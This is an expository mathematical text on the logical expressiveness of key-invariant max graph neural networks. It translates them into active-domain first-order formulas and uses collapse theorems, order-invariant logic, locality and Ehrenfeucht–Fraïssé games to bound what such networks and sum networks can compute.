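Key-invariant max networks compute only properties that order-invariant first-order logic can define, whatever their combination functions are. Formulas of this logic may compare nodes in a linear order, but their truth doesn't depend on the choice of order. They contain no arithmetic, whereas a network can apply any function to the keys. The proof in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* eliminates these functions in two steps. It first translates the network into a formula that still contains the combination functions but quantifies only over nodes. It then replaces the functions with comparisons between nodes, as the next section explains.

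### Treating each node as its key

All keys in a graph are different, so one can identify each node with its key. A keyed graph then becomes an embedded finite graph, which is a finite graph whose nodes are real numbers. It sits inside an infinite structure

(ℝ, <, f₁, …, f_m, V, E, p₁, …, p_n),

where f₁, …, f_m are functions on the reals, V is the finite set of nodes, E is the set of edges, and p_i is the set of nodes with the i-th label. Formulas over this structure can apply the functions to nodes. For example,

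∃x ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ y = x · x + 1)

is true if some edge joins a number x to x² + 1.

Libkin's *Embedded Finite Models and Constraint Databases* (2006) treats finite structures of any kind inside an infinite one. Database theorists developed the subject because tables often contain numbers and queries do arithmetic with them. Libkin's shorter introduction, *Embedded Finite Models* (2006), gives the example of a table of distances between cities. A query can find pairs of cities connected through a third city by a route shorter than 100, which involves adding two entries of the table.

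The examples below use a graph with nodes 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20. Its edges connect node 4 to nodes 2, 5 and 9, and node 2 to node 20.

### Quantifying over nodes or over all reals

The active domain is the finite set of reals that occur in the relations V, E, p₁, …, p_n. Since V is one of them, the active domain is exactly the set of nodes. Without V, it would leave out any isolated node that has no labels.

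A natural quantifier (∃x or ∀x) ranges over all reals, while an active-domain quantifier (∃x ∈ adom or ∀x ∈ adom) ranges over only the active domain. An active-domain formula uses only active-domain quantifiers, but its functions may still take values outside the active domain. For instance, ∃x ∈ adom (3x + 1 > 60) is true in the example graph because of node 20, although 3 · 20 + 1 = 61 is not a node. One can evaluate such a formula by trying all the nodes in turn, if one can compute its functions.

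In a plain finite graph, quantifiers range only over the nodes, so natural and active-domain quantification are the same. They differ if the nodes come from an infinite set, even one without any functions. Libkin gives the example ∀x E(x, x), which should mean that every node has an edge to itself. With a natural quantifier, it is false in every finite graph, because infinitely many elements of the set have no edges.

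The choice of quantifier changes the meaning of this formula, but it doesn't change which properties one can define. An active-domain quantifier is easy to express with a natural one, since ∃y ∈ adom φ means the same as ∃y (V(y) ∧ φ). Hull and Su proved the converse for sets without functions or an order. The idea is that elements outside the graph all look alike, as they have no labels and no edges. To eliminate ∃y from a formula about x and y, one distinguishes three possibilities:

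- y is a node, which an active-domain quantifier covers.
- y is x, so one can write x in its place.
- y is some other element outside the graph. Every label of y, every edge at y and the equation y = x are then false, and one can replace them by "false" in the formula.

Once formulas contain real functions, numbers outside the graph no longer look alike, and a natural quantifier can single one out. Van den Bussche, in *Constraint databases*, considers a finite set R of pairs of reals and the sentence

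∃r ∀x ∀y (R(x, y) → x² + y² = r²),

which means that all the pairs lie on one circle around the origin. The pairs (1, 8) and (4, 7) do, since 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. But the radius √65 doesn't occur in either pair, so the sentence would become false if ∃r ranged over the active domain. It is possible to avoid the radius by referring to two members of the active domain instead:

∃x₀ ∃y₀ ∀x ∀y (R(x, y) → x² + y² = x₀² + y₀²).

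All four quantifiers can now range over the active domain, as long as it isn't empty.

Sometimes the order alone is enough to replace a quantifier over the real numbers with quantifiers over nodes. *Embedded Finite Models Beyond Restricted Quantifier Collapse* (Benedikt and Hrushovski, 2023) gives an example that can be stated for graphs with blue and red nodes. "Some real number is greater than every blue node and less than every red node" is equivalent to "every blue node is less than every red node", which quantifies only over nodes.

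A general method removes natural quantifiers from formulas that use only addition and comparisons. Libkin explains it for a formula ∃z φ in which φ compares z with finitely many linear functions of nodes and has no natural quantifiers of its own. In a given graph, these functions take finitely many values, and the truth of φ stays the same while z moves between two consecutive values. It is therefore enough to test the values themselves, the midpoint between any two of them, and the numbers 1 below and 1 above each value. If the blue nodes are 2 and 5 and the only red node is 9, the midpoint (5 + 9)/2 = 7 lies between the two colours. The new formula quantifies over nodes u and u′ and replaces z with (u + u′)/2. Natural quantifiers can also be removed if formulas may multiply real numbers, though the proof is harder.

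With other functions, natural quantifiers can add a lot of expressive power. Suppose the keys are positive whole numbers and the functions are addition, multiplication and cos(2πx). A real number c is whole exactly when cos(2πc) = 1, so formulas can quantify over whole numbers. Libkin shows that with addition and multiplication on the whole numbers, formulas with natural quantifiers can define every computable property of finite structures.

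He uses prime numbers to define whether a finite set has an even number of elements. For example, if node 4 has neighbours 2, 5 and 9, the set is encoded by the product of the second, fifth and ninth primes, c = 3 · 11 · 23 = 759. A formula can describe c as the number that is divisible by the x-th prime exactly when x is a neighbour of node 4, and is not divisible by the square of any prime. It can then test whether c has an even number of prime factors. Here c has three, so node 4 has an odd number of neighbours.

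### Why the values need witnesses

Natural quantifiers would make networks easy to translate, but for arbitrary combination functions the translation would not give a useful upper bound. For every number that the network computes, one could write a formula meaning "the value at v is z". If a layer computes f(x, y) from two earlier values, the new formula would begin with ∃x ∃y, state that x and y are the earlier values at v, and add z = f(x, y). However, the cosine example shows that formulas of this kind can also define "an even number of neighbours", which no key-invariant max network can compute.

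With active-domain quantifiers, the easy translation fails in the first layer. If the layer computes 3x + 1 from the key x, then node 2 gets the value 7. Since 7 is not a node, no quantified variable can take that value.

The formula can still use the expression 3v + 1, where v is the node itself, until the network takes a maximum. At node 4, the largest value among the neighbours is 28, which comes from node 9 (3 · 9 + 1 = 28). In another graph, the maximum could come from a different node, so no fixed expression in v gives the right value in every graph.

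However, the neighbour that attains the maximum is always a node, so a variable can stand for it. For example, the fixed function 3w + 1 and a formula true only for w = 9 together describe the value 28. The value can be any real number, but the formula only has to identify its witness, the node w. The midpoint (u + u′)/2 in Libkin's method is also a fixed function applied to nodes.

### The induction

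Every number in the network's vectors is the value of an expression built from the labels, the key, the combination functions and an operator Max. The value of Max(e) at v is the largest value of e among v's neighbours, or 0 if v has no neighbours. Different positions of the aggregated vector may get their maxima from different neighbours, so the translation treats each position as a separate expression. It also splits each combination function that outputs a vector into one function per position.

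In the formulas from here on, all quantifiers range over the active domain. The translation assigns to each expression e a finite list of cases. Case i consists of a formula φ_i(v, w) and a function F_i, where w is a tuple of variables. The length of the tuple may differ from case to case, and it may be 0. The list must have two properties at every node v of every embedded finite graph:

- There is exactly one case i for which some tuple w of nodes satisfies φ_i(v, w), and in that case there is exactly one such tuple.
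- The value of e at v is F_i(w).

The induction starts with keys and labels. The key has a single case, with the formula w = v and the function F(w) = w. A label p has two cases, neither with witnesses. The formula p(v) has the value 1, and ¬p(v) has the value 0.

For an expression f(e₁, e₂), where f is a combination function, one forms a new case from every case i of e₁ and every case j of e₂. If the cases of e₂ have the formulas φ′_j and the functions F′_j, the new case has

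φ_i(v, w) ∧ φ′_j(v, w′) as its formula, and f(F_i(w), F′_j(w′)) as its function.

The new tuple consists of w followed by w′. Exactly one case and one tuple apply to each of e₁ and e₂, so the same is true of their combination. Functions with more arguments work the same way, although the number of cases can grow quickly. Ten arguments with two cases each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

The expression ifPos(p, key, 0) from the previous section has the following two cases.

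| | Formula | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | p(v) ∧ w = v | ifPos(1, w, 0) = w |
| Case 2 | ¬p(v) ∧ w = v | ifPos(0, w, 0) = 0 |

### The maximum over neighbours

Suppose e has cases 1, …, m with formulas φ_i and functions F_i. Then Max(e) has m + 1 cases. One covers isolated nodes, with the formula ¬∃u E(v, u) and the value 0. Every other node gets its value from a neighbour, which may fall under any of the m cases of e, so the other m cases of Max(e) use the same functions F_i. We construct their formulas in three steps.

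The first formula describes the candidates, which are the tuples that belong to some neighbour of v:

Cand_i(v, w) = ∃u (E(v, u) ∧ φ_i(u, w)).

The second selects the candidates with the largest value. It compares each candidate with those from all the cases:

Top_i(v, w) = Cand_i(v, w) ∧ ⋀_j ∀w′ (Cand_j(v, w′) → F_j(w′) ≤ F_i(w)).

Several candidates may share the largest value. The third formula chooses one of them, by taking the first case that contains such a candidate and then the first tuple in lexicographic order:

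ψ_i(v, w) = Top_i(v, w) ∧ ⋀_(j<i) ¬∃w′ Top_j(v, w′) ∧ ∀w′ (Top_i(v, w′) → w ≤ w′).

Lexicographic order compares two tuples by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. A formula can express it using < and =.

If v has a neighbour, there is at least one candidate, and there are only finitely many because each neighbour contributes exactly one case and one tuple. Some candidate therefore has the largest value, and breaking ties leaves exactly one. This proves both properties for Max(e).

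Suppose that nodes 2 and 5 of the example graph have the label p and the others don't. For Max(ifPos(p, key, 0)), the formulas select these witnesses:

| Node v | Candidates in case 1 | Candidates in case 2 | Maximum | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 5, with values 2 and 5 | 9, with value 0 | 5 | case 1, w = 5 |
| 2 | none | 4 and 20, both with value 0 | 0 | case 2, w = 4 |
| 20 | 2, with value 2 | none | 2 | case 1, w = 2 |

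The proof in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* needs two corrections here. It uses "minimal" where the argument requires the maximum, and it chooses the function by the labels of v instead of those of the neighbour. Node 4 has no label, so its own labels would select the function for unlabelled nodes, which is always 0. But the maximum at node 4 is 5, which comes from a labelled neighbour. Giving Max(e) a case for each case of e fixes the problem, and the theorem is unaffected.

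The paper also handles isolated nodes separately at the start of the proof rather than in each step. This works because edges run both ways, so if v has a neighbour, every node that can influence the result at v has one too.

When maxima are nested, witnesses can be further away. Let h be the expression key · Max(key), which multiplies a node's key by the largest key among its neighbours. Its value at a node with neighbours has two witnesses, the node itself and the neighbour with the largest key. Computing Max(h) at node 4 involves three candidates:

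| Neighbour of node 4 | Its largest neighbour | Value of h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 |

The witnesses (2, 20) give the maximum, 40, although 9 is the neighbour with the largest key. Node 20 is two steps away from node 4. In general, each application of Max adds at most one step, so the witnesses for an expression with L nested maxima lie within distance L of v. If node 20 had the key 18, the pairs (2, 18) and (9, 4) would both give 36, and the lexicographic order would select (2, 18).

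### The threshold

A network accepts a node if the final value is greater than 0. If e is the expression for this value, the formula for the whole network is

⋁_i ∃w (φ_i(v, w) ∧ F_i(w) > 0).

For the other acceptance policies, the matching condition, such as F_i(w) ≥ 1, replaces F_i(w) > 0. The functions occur only in comparisons, both here and in the formulas for the maximum. Quantifiers range only over the nodes to which the functions apply, not over the functions' values.

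### The formula for "at least two neighbours"

The network at the start of the previous section subtracts the smallest neighbouring key, −Max(−key), from the largest. It therefore computes

Max(key) + Max(−key).

The translation assigns these cases to its parts:

| Expression | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| key | w = v | w |
| −key | w = v | −w |
| Max(key), no neighbours | ¬∃u E(v, u) | 0 |
| Max(key), otherwise | E(v, w) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → y ≤ w) | w |
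| Max(−key), no neighbours | ¬∃u E(v, u) | 0 |
| Max(−key), otherwise | E(v, w) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → −y ≤ −w) | −w |

The table uses E(v, w) in place of the equivalent candidate formula ∃u (E(v, u) ∧ w = u). It also omits tie-breaking, since different nodes have different keys.

Each maximum has two cases, so the sum has four. Two of them would require v to be isolated and to have a neighbour at the same time, and one can drop them. If v is isolated, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. Otherwise it is w₁ − w₂, where w₁ is the witness for the first maximum and w₂ the witness for the second. With the threshold, the complete formula is

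(¬∃u E(v, u) ∧ 0 > 0)
∨ ∃w₁ ∃w₂ (E(v, w₁) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → y ≤ w₁)
∧ E(v, w₂) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → −y ≤ −w₂)
∧ w₁ − w₂ > 0).

The part before ∨ is never true, because 0 is not greater than 0.

To evaluate the rest at node 4, one looks for w₁ and w₂ among its neighbours 2, 5 and 9. Neither 2 nor 5 can be w₁, since 9 is larger than both, so w₁ = 9. For w₂, the formula requires −2, −5 and −9 all to be at most −w₂. The choice w₂ = 5 fails because −2 is greater than −5, and w₂ = 9 fails for the same reason. Only w₂ = 2 remains. The last condition is then 9 − 2 > 0, so the formula is true at node 4. The results for the whole graph are:

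| Node v | Neighbours | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ − w₂ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 | true |
| 4 | 2, 5, 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | true |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | false |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | false |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | false |

The differences 16 and 7 are not nodes, so the formula would be false at every node of this graph if we replaced its last condition with ∃z (z = w₁ − w₂ ∧ z > 0), where z ranges over the active domain. With a natural quantifier for z, the formula would be correct again.

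One can remove the arithmetic from this formula by hand. The condition −y ≤ −w₂ means w₂ ≤ y, and w₁ − w₂ > 0 means w₂ < w₁. The resulting formula involves edges and the order of the nodes, and it is true exactly when v has at least two neighbours.

### Networks that depend on their keys

The induction does not use key-invariance, so the translation also applies to networks without it. For example, a network that outputs a node's key accepts the nodes with positive keys. The translation gives ∃w (w = v ∧ w > 0), which is equivalent to v > 0. The network and the formula agree on every keyed graph, although both change their answer when a node's key changes from 2 to −2. If the network is key-invariant, so is its formula, because the two agree for every choice of keys. Removing the arithmetic will depend on the formula's key-invariance.

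The induction also doesn't restrict the combination functions, which may be discontinuous or uncomputable. For example, let d(x) be 1 if x is a whole number that encodes a computer program that eventually stops, and 0 otherwise. No algorithm can compute d, but a one-layer network can apply it to the key, and the translation gives a formula equivalent to d(v) > 0. The formula needs only a symbol for each of the network's finitely many combination functions.

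The maximum is essential, however, because the value of Max(e) always comes from a single neighbour, which comparisons can identify. A sum can depend on all the neighbours at once, so no fixed number of witnesses is enough.

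## From active-domain formulas to order-invariant first-order logic

The active-domain formula of a max network still applies the network's combination functions to the nodes. If the network is key-invariant, the formula's result doesn't depend on which real numbers the nodes are. A theorem Benedikt and Libkin proved in 2000 then lets us replace all the functions with comparisons between nodes.

### Generic formulas

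Let G be a finite graph whose nodes are real numbers, and let π be a function that maps different nodes to different reals. Let π(G) be the graph obtained from G by replacing each node x with π(x), keeping all labels and edges. A formula φ with one free variable is generic if, for all G and π and every node v, φ is true at v in G exactly when it is true at π(v) in π(G). It is locally generic if this holds whenever π preserves the order of the nodes.

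| Property of v | Generic | Locally generic |
|---|---|---|
| v has at least two neighbours | yes | yes |
| v is larger than all its neighbours | no | yes |
| v + 1 is a neighbour of v | no | no |
| v is positive | no | no |

The formula of a key-invariant network is generic, because applying π amounts to choosing other keys.

The theorem applies to any infinite set U with a linear order and arbitrary further functions and relations. Every locally generic active-domain formula over U is then equivalent, on all finite graphs with nodes in U, to an active-domain formula that uses only edges, labels, equality and the order. Local genericity is necessary because every active-domain formula that uses only the order is itself locally generic.

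### Numbers on which arithmetic reduces to order

An arithmetic condition can become very simple for well-chosen numbers. For example, if x and y are even integers, x + 1 < y is equivalent to x < y, because the next even integer after x is x + 2.

Libkin gives the example "no edge joins a number to its square". This sentence is false if an edge joins 2 and 4, but it is true in every graph whose nodes all have the form 3^(3^i) for i ≥ 1, such as 27 and 19,683. The square of such a number is 3^(2 · 3^i), and 2 · 3^i is not a power of 3. The nodes of any finite graph can be moved to numbers of this form, so if the sentence were generic, it would be true in every finite graph. The edge between 2 and 4 shows that it is not generic.

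Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a suitable set of numbers exists for any condition. It states that if we divide all increasing m-tuples x₁ < … < x_m from an infinite ordered set into finitely many classes, then some infinite subset has all its increasing m-tuples in the same class.

Suppose the condition A(x, y) is on pairs of whole numbers, and let x₁ be the smallest number in the set. Either A(x₁, y) is true for infinitely many larger y in the set, or it is false for infinitely many. We keep only an infinite set of these y for which A(x₁, y) has the same truth value, and let x₂ be the smallest number kept. Repeating this gives an infinite sequence in which the truth of A(x_i, x_j) for i < j depends only on i. This truth value is the same for infinitely many i, and the corresponding x_i form the required subset. For longer tuples, we can use induction on m.

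An atom's variables may also be in another order, or some of them may be equal. Two variables have three possible arrangements (x < y, x = y and x > y), three variables have 13, and four have 75. We apply Ramsey's theorem once for each arrangement of each arithmetic atom, each time within the infinite set left by the previous step. Since a formula has finitely many atoms, this ends with an infinite set Y on which the truth of every arithmetic atom depends only on the order of its arguments.

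If the atoms are linear inequalities, one can find such a set without Ramsey's theorem. The powers of a large enough number N work, because the largest variable with a non-zero coefficient then determines the sign of the expression. For example, on the powers of 11, the atom 3x − y + 7 > 0 is equivalent to y ≤ x. If y > x, then y is at least 11x, so the inequality is false, and if y ≤ x, it is true.

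### Moving the graph

Let φ be a locally generic active-domain formula whose edge and label predicates apply only to variables, as in the translation of a max network. Let ψ be the formula obtained from φ by replacing each arithmetic atom with the order condition equivalent to it on Y.

If all nodes of a graph belong to Y, then φ and ψ are true at the same nodes. Their atoms agree on all nodes, and their quantifiers range over nothing else. For any other graph G with n nodes, choose n elements of Y, and let π map the nodes of G to them in increasing order. The following statements are then equivalent:

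- φ is true at v in G.
- φ is true at π(v) in π(G), because φ is locally generic.
- ψ is true at π(v) in π(G), because the nodes of π(G) belong to Y.
- ψ is true at v in G, because ψ uses only the order, which π preserves.

This proves the theorem. The formula ψ has the same quantifiers as φ, but the argument doesn't give a way to compute ψ if the functions are arbitrary.

An example is a variant of the network for "at least two neighbours" that first applies a function f to the keys. Let f(x) = 1/x for x ≠ 0 and f(0) = 0. Since f maps different keys to different numbers, this doesn't change the network's answers. For a node with neighbours, the translation gives

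∃w₁ ∃w₂ (E(v, w₁) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → f(y) ≤ f(w₁))
∧ E(v, w₂) ∧ ∀y (E(v, y) → f(w₂) ≤ f(y))
∧ f(w₁) − f(w₂) > 0).

Y can be the set of positive reals, because f reverses the order there. The condition f(y) ≤ f(w₁) becomes w₁ ≤ y, f(w₂) ≤ f(y) becomes y ≤ w₂, and the last condition becomes w₁ < w₂. In the new formula, w₁ is the smallest neighbour and w₂ is the largest.

Now suppose that v has neighbours −2 and 5, which are not both positive. The values of f are −0.5 and 0.2, so the original formula holds with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2, and the new one holds with w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 5. The witnesses differ, but both formulas are true whenever v has at least two neighbours.

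The formula ψ depends on the choice of Y. The condition x + 1 < y means x < y if Y is the set of even integers, but is always false if Y is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. If φ is "v has a neighbour greater than v + 1", the first choice gives "v has a larger neighbour" and the second gives "false". These formulas aren't equivalent, which is possible only because φ is not locally generic.

### Why the quantifiers must stay inside the graph

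The proof breaks down if a quantifier can leave Y. Take the formula

∃z (x < z ∧ z < x + 1)

with z ranging over all reals. It is true for every x, for instance because of z = x + ½. If x and z are even integers, z < x + 1 means z ≤ x. Replacing the atom accordingly gives ∃z (x < z ∧ z ≤ x), which is always false. The replacement isn't valid for x + ½, which is not an even integer.

The theorem itself also fails for natural quantifiers. Over the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, a formula with natural quantifiers can express whether a finite set has an even number of elements, using the coding by prime numbers described in the previous section. No active-domain formula over the same structure can do this, because by the theorem there would be an equivalent formula that uses only the order, and no such formula exists, as shown below.

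In some structures, however, natural quantifiers cause no problems. An ordered structure is o-minimal if every set of elements definable by a formula is a finite union of intervals and single points. The real field (the reals with addition, multiplication and the order) is o-minimal because its formulas reduce to polynomial inequalities, and a polynomial that isn't always 0 changes sign only finitely often. Adding the cosine function breaks o-minimality, because formulas can then define the set of integers.

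A structure has quantifier elimination if every formula without edges or labels is equivalent to one without quantifiers. Libkin proves that one can eliminate natural quantifiers over any o-minimal structure with this property. Consider ∃z α, where α quantifies only over nodes. For each choice of nodes, the values of z that make an arithmetic atom true form a limited number of intervals, and the limit depends only on the formula. If some z satisfies α, then so does every number in the intersection of the intervals that contain z, taken over all atoms and all choices of nodes.

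Because there are finitely many of these intervals, their intersection equals the intersection of two of them, one with the rightmost left end and one with the leftmost right end. The new formula can therefore quantify over the nodes that determine these two intervals instead of over z.

Quantifier elimination alone is not enough. Any structure has quantifier elimination after a symbol is added for every relation that its formulas define. With these symbols added to the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, the even-size property is still definable with natural quantifiers but not by an active-domain formula. Adding the symbols to an o-minimal structure is harmless, because they create no new definable sets and the theorem of Benedikt and Libkin allows arbitrary relations. Therefore, over every o-minimal structure on the reals, locally generic formulas with natural quantifiers can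 define only what active-domain formulas with the order can.

Libkin's examples of o-minimal structures include the reals with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. This structure can define ReLU, all semilinear functions and the sigmoid. For max networks with these combination functions, the easy translation with natural quantifiers would give the same upper bound. Active-domain quantification is essential for arbitrary combination functions, including the cosine.

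### Quantifying over neurons instead of reals

A query about a trained neural network can also quantify over the elements of a finite structure instead of the real numbers. Let F be the function that a feedforward ReLU network computes. The formula ∃x (F(x) > 5) treats the network as a black box and quantifies over all real inputs. The logic FO(SUM) instead treats the network as a finite graph of neurons, with a weight on each edge and a bias at each neuron. Its variables range over neurons, and its terms do arithmetic with the weights and biases and can sum over all neurons that satisfy a formula.

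*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) proves that FO(SUM) can simulate quantification over the reals if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. Any sentence about F that uses addition, comparisons, multiplication by constants and quantifiers over the reals then has an equivalent in FO(SUM).

The simplest case is a network with one input and one hidden layer. If a hidden neuron u has input weight w(u) ≠ 0 and bias b(u), it can change the slope of F only at

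x = −b(u)/w(u).

F is linear between these points. If there is at least one such point, F exceeds 5 somewhere exactly when it exceeds 5 at one of these points or grows without bound on the far left or far right. FO(SUM) can express F and its outermost slopes as sums over neurons. A quantifier over neurons can therefore replace the quantifier over inputs, with the neuron u representing the number −b(u)/w(u). With more than one input, the proof divides the input space into finitely many cells and represents each cell by a tuple of neurons.

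FO(SUM) can also use sums to express properties that quantifiers over the reals can't, such as "the integral of F from 0 to 1 is 0". To show this, Grohe and colleagues take two disjoint finite sets A and B of numbers between 0 and 1 and construct a function with an upward tooth at each element of A, an equally large downward tooth at each element of B, and the value 0 elsewhere. Its integral is 0 exactly when A and B have equally many elements. If a formula with quantifiers over the reals could express that the integral is 0, even with the help of multiplication, then such a formula could also express that A and B have equally many elements. This second property is generic, so by the results above a formula that uses only the order would also define it, which is impossible.

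If the depth of the networks is not fixed, FO(SUM) can't even express F(0) = 0, because it has no recursion. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) add recursion to the logic in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* and show that, without a bound on depth, some very simple questions about F are NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

### What follows for max networks

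Let ψ be a formula that uses only the order and is equivalent to the active-domain formula of a key-invariant max network. For any graph and any linear order on its nodes, we can choose keys that increase along this order. The truth value of ψ at a node is then the network's answer for these keys. Since the network gives the same answer for all keys, ψ has the same truth value for all orders. Every key-invariant max network therefore has an equivalent formula in order-invariant first-order logic.

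For example, the formula for "at least two neighbours" becomes

∃y ∃z (E(v, y) ∧ E(v, z) ∧ y < z).

Its truth doesn't depend on the order, and here one can even avoid the order by writing y ≠ z.

*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* points out that the proof only requires that applying an increasing bijection of the reals to all keys leaves the network's answer unchanged. This makes the formula locally generic, since any increasing map between two finite sets of reals extends to such a bijection. A max network with this weaker invariance defines a property of linearly ordered graphs that a first-order formula using the order can also define.

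The paper's example is a network that finds the smallest key k among the neighbours labelled p and the largest key k′ among those labelled q, and then outputs k′ − k. It first applies the sigmoid to all keys, so that it can ignore neighbours without the relevant label. The matching formula is

∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ p(y) ∧ q(z) ∧ y < z).

The network accepts x if x has one p-neighbour with key 2 and one q-neighbour with key 5. It also accepts x if the keys are 20 and 21, but swapping the two keys makes it reject x. The network is therefore not key-invariant, and the formula is not order-invariant.

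Both results give only upper bounds. First-order logic can express the property "some node of the graph is red" without using the order, but no max network computes it, because the red node may be too far away.

### What an arbitrary order can add

An order-invariant formula can't depend on which order one chooses, so it may seem that the order is useless. Gurevich showed in the 1980s that this is not the case on finite structures. His example translates into graphs with two kinds of node, which represent points and sets of points. An edge joins a point to each set that contains it, and every set of points has exactly one node. With four points, for instance, the graph has 4 + 16 = 20 nodes. First-order sentences can describe these graphs by requiring that

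- some set has no points;
- for every set and every point outside it, another set contains exactly the points of the first set and this further point;
- no two sets have the same points.

On finite graphs, the first two conditions ensure that every set of points occurs.

The property is that the number of points is even. An order-invariant formula for it states that some set contains the first point but not the last, and exactly one of any two consecutive points. For the order a, b, c, d, that set is {a, c}, and for b, d, a, c, it is {a, b}. With three points in the order a, b, c, the only candidate is {a, c}, which contains the last point. Such a set therefore exists exactly when the number of points is even, whatever their order.

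Without the order, first-order logic can't define this property. In the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game on two such graphs, the sets picked so far divide the points into regions. Duplicator only has to keep corresponding regions either equal in size or both large. She can do this for k rounds if both graphs have enough points, even if one has an even number of points and the other an odd number.

The separation is specific to finite structures. Aoki (2026) notes in *Order-Invariant CFO Contains Local-Order-Invariant FO* that any formula that is order-invariant on all structures, including infinite ones, is equivalent to one that does not use the order. This follows from Craig's interpolation theorem: if one formula implies another, then some formula that uses only their common symbols lies between them. Let φ be order-invariant, and let φ′ be the same formula with a different symbol for the order.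 If both symbols stand for linear orders, φ implies φ′. The formula between them can't contain either symbol, and it is equivalent to φ. This argument does not work on finite structures because the interpolation theorem fails there.

Even a small part of the information in an order can let first-order logic define more properties. Rossman found a property that first-order logic can't define alone but can define if formulas can refer to the next node in an arbitrary order, without otherwise comparing nodes' positions.

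### Locality and parity

Grohe and Schwentick proved that order-invariant formulas are local, meaning that for each formula there is a distance r such that the formula has the same truth value at any two nodes of the same graph whose surroundings up to distance r are isomorphic. A formula that depends on the order may not be local. For example, "x is the smallest node" can distinguish two nodes with isomorphic surroundings.

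The theorem implies that order-invariant first-order logic can't define "some path leads from x to a red node". In a graph of two long paths, one with a red end, the middle nodes of the two paths have isomorphic neighborhoods, but only one of them has a path to a red node.

Locality doesn't rule out "an even number of neighbours", which depends only on nodes at distance 1, so another argument is needed. Consider a formula with k nested quantifiers that may use the order, and two stars, one with n unlabelled leaves and the other with n + 1, where n is at least 2ᵏ. Order the nodes of each star so that the centre comes first. The leaves then differ only in their positions in the order.

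In the game with k rounds, the leaves picked so far divide the remaining ones into gaps. With r rounds left, a gap is long if it contains at least 2^r − 1 leaves. Duplicator keeps each pair of corresponding gaps either equal in size or both long. If Spoiler picks a leaf in a long gap, it splits the gap into two parts, at least one of which is long for the remaining r − 1 rounds. If the other part is not long, Duplicator copies its exact size. Otherwise she makes both of her parts long too. She therefore wins, and the formula has the same truth value at both centres, although one has an even number of leaves and the other an odd number.

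Hence no first-order formula with the order defines "an even number of neighbours", whether or not the formula is order-invariant. By the results for networks, no max network computes this property if its answers stay the same under order-preserving changes of keys. In Gurevich's example, a formula can define whether the number of points is even only because the graph also contains a node for each set of points, whereas the stars have no such nodes.

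### Graphs on which the order adds nothing

Ghasemi and Grange (2026), in *Order-invariant cluster first-order logic on graph classes of bounded degree*, observe that all known examples that separate the two logics have a very complex structure. On several simpler classes of finite structures, order-invariant first-order logic has no more power than plain first-order logic, or at least no more than monadic second-order logic:

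| Class | Order-invariant first-order logic |
|---|---|
| Strings and trees | equals first-order logic |
| Bounded tree-depth | equals first-order logic |
| Bounded shrub-depth | equals first-order logic |
| Bounded degree | lies within monadic second-order logic; equality with first-order logic is open |
| Bounded tree-width | lies within monadic second-order logic |
| Planar graphs | lies within monadic second-order logic |

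A class has bounded tree-depth if one can arrange the nodes of each graph in rooted trees of bounded height so that every edge joins a node to one of its ancestors. Shrub-depth is a related measure that can also be small for graphs with many edges. Aoki derives the result for shrub-depth by combining several earlier results. Tree-width measures how closely a graph resembles a tree.

One way to prove equality is to construct suitable orders. Suppose that for each k there is an m such that any two graphs in the class that agree on all plain first-order formulas with m nested quantifiers can be ordered so that they also agree on all formulas with k nested quantifiers that may use the order. An order-invariant formula with k nested quantifiers then has the same truth value in both graphs, so its truth depends only on which plain formulas with m nested quantifiers are true. There are finitely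 many of these up to equivalence, so the order-invariant formula is equivalent to a plain one.

For graphs of bounded degree, Ghasemi and Grange give such a construction for a logic that can compare nodes from different parts of the graph only in limited ways. In another partial result, Bednarczyk and Grange (2023) prove in *About the Expressive Power and Complexity of Order-Invariance with Two Variables* that order-invariant formulas with two variables define only first-order properties on classes of bounded degree. They suspect that this is false for finite structures in general.

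On graphs with bounded degree and a bounded number of labels, every key-invariant network has an equivalent in plain first-order logic, whatever its aggregation functions. A network with L layers depends only on the part of the graph within distance L of the node. On these graphs, that part has finitely many possible forms up to isomorphism, and a first-order formula can describe each of them.

### Do max networks need the order?

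It is open whether the same is true of key-invariant max networks on all finite graphs. The known examples don't use the additional power of an order. Every formula of LDDL, the dynamic logic for semilinear max networks, has a plain first-order equivalent, because LDDL programs describe a bounded number of steps and the counting operator only tests for exactly one node. Plain first-order formulas can also describe any finite connected graph up to isomorphism.

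Another version of the collapse theorem removes the order as well, but it doesn't apply to max networks. Libkin states it for generic active-domain formulas whose arithmetic atoms are equations between real-analytic functions, such as polynomials. Given countably many such functions, none of them 0 everywhere, there is an infinite set of reals such that none of the functions is 0 at any tuple of different elements. On this set, each equation between different nodes is either always true or always false, so one can replace it with that truth value without using the order. The formula of a max network also needs inequalities to identify the largest value.

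Gurevich's example doesn't settle the question either, because it isn't clear that a max network could compute it. The order-invariant formula refers to consecutive points, and finding the point after p means finding the smallest key larger than p's. But in each layer a node sends the same value to all its neighbours, so it can't send its key only to those with smaller keys.

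## Networks that sum over nodes with unique identifiers

The translation of max networks into active-domain formulas doesn't work for sums, because a sum has no single witness. If a node's neighbours have the keys 2, 5 and 9, all three contribute to the sum, 16. A node can have any number of neighbours, so a formula with a fixed number of variables can't always use a separate variable for each one.

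No other translation into active-domain formulas exists either. A sum network with a cosine can test whether a node has an even number of neighbours, and it is key-invariant because it does not use the keys. An equivalent active-domain formula would be generic, so by the collapse theorem some first-order formula with an order would define this property. The game on stars in the previous section shows that no such formula exists.

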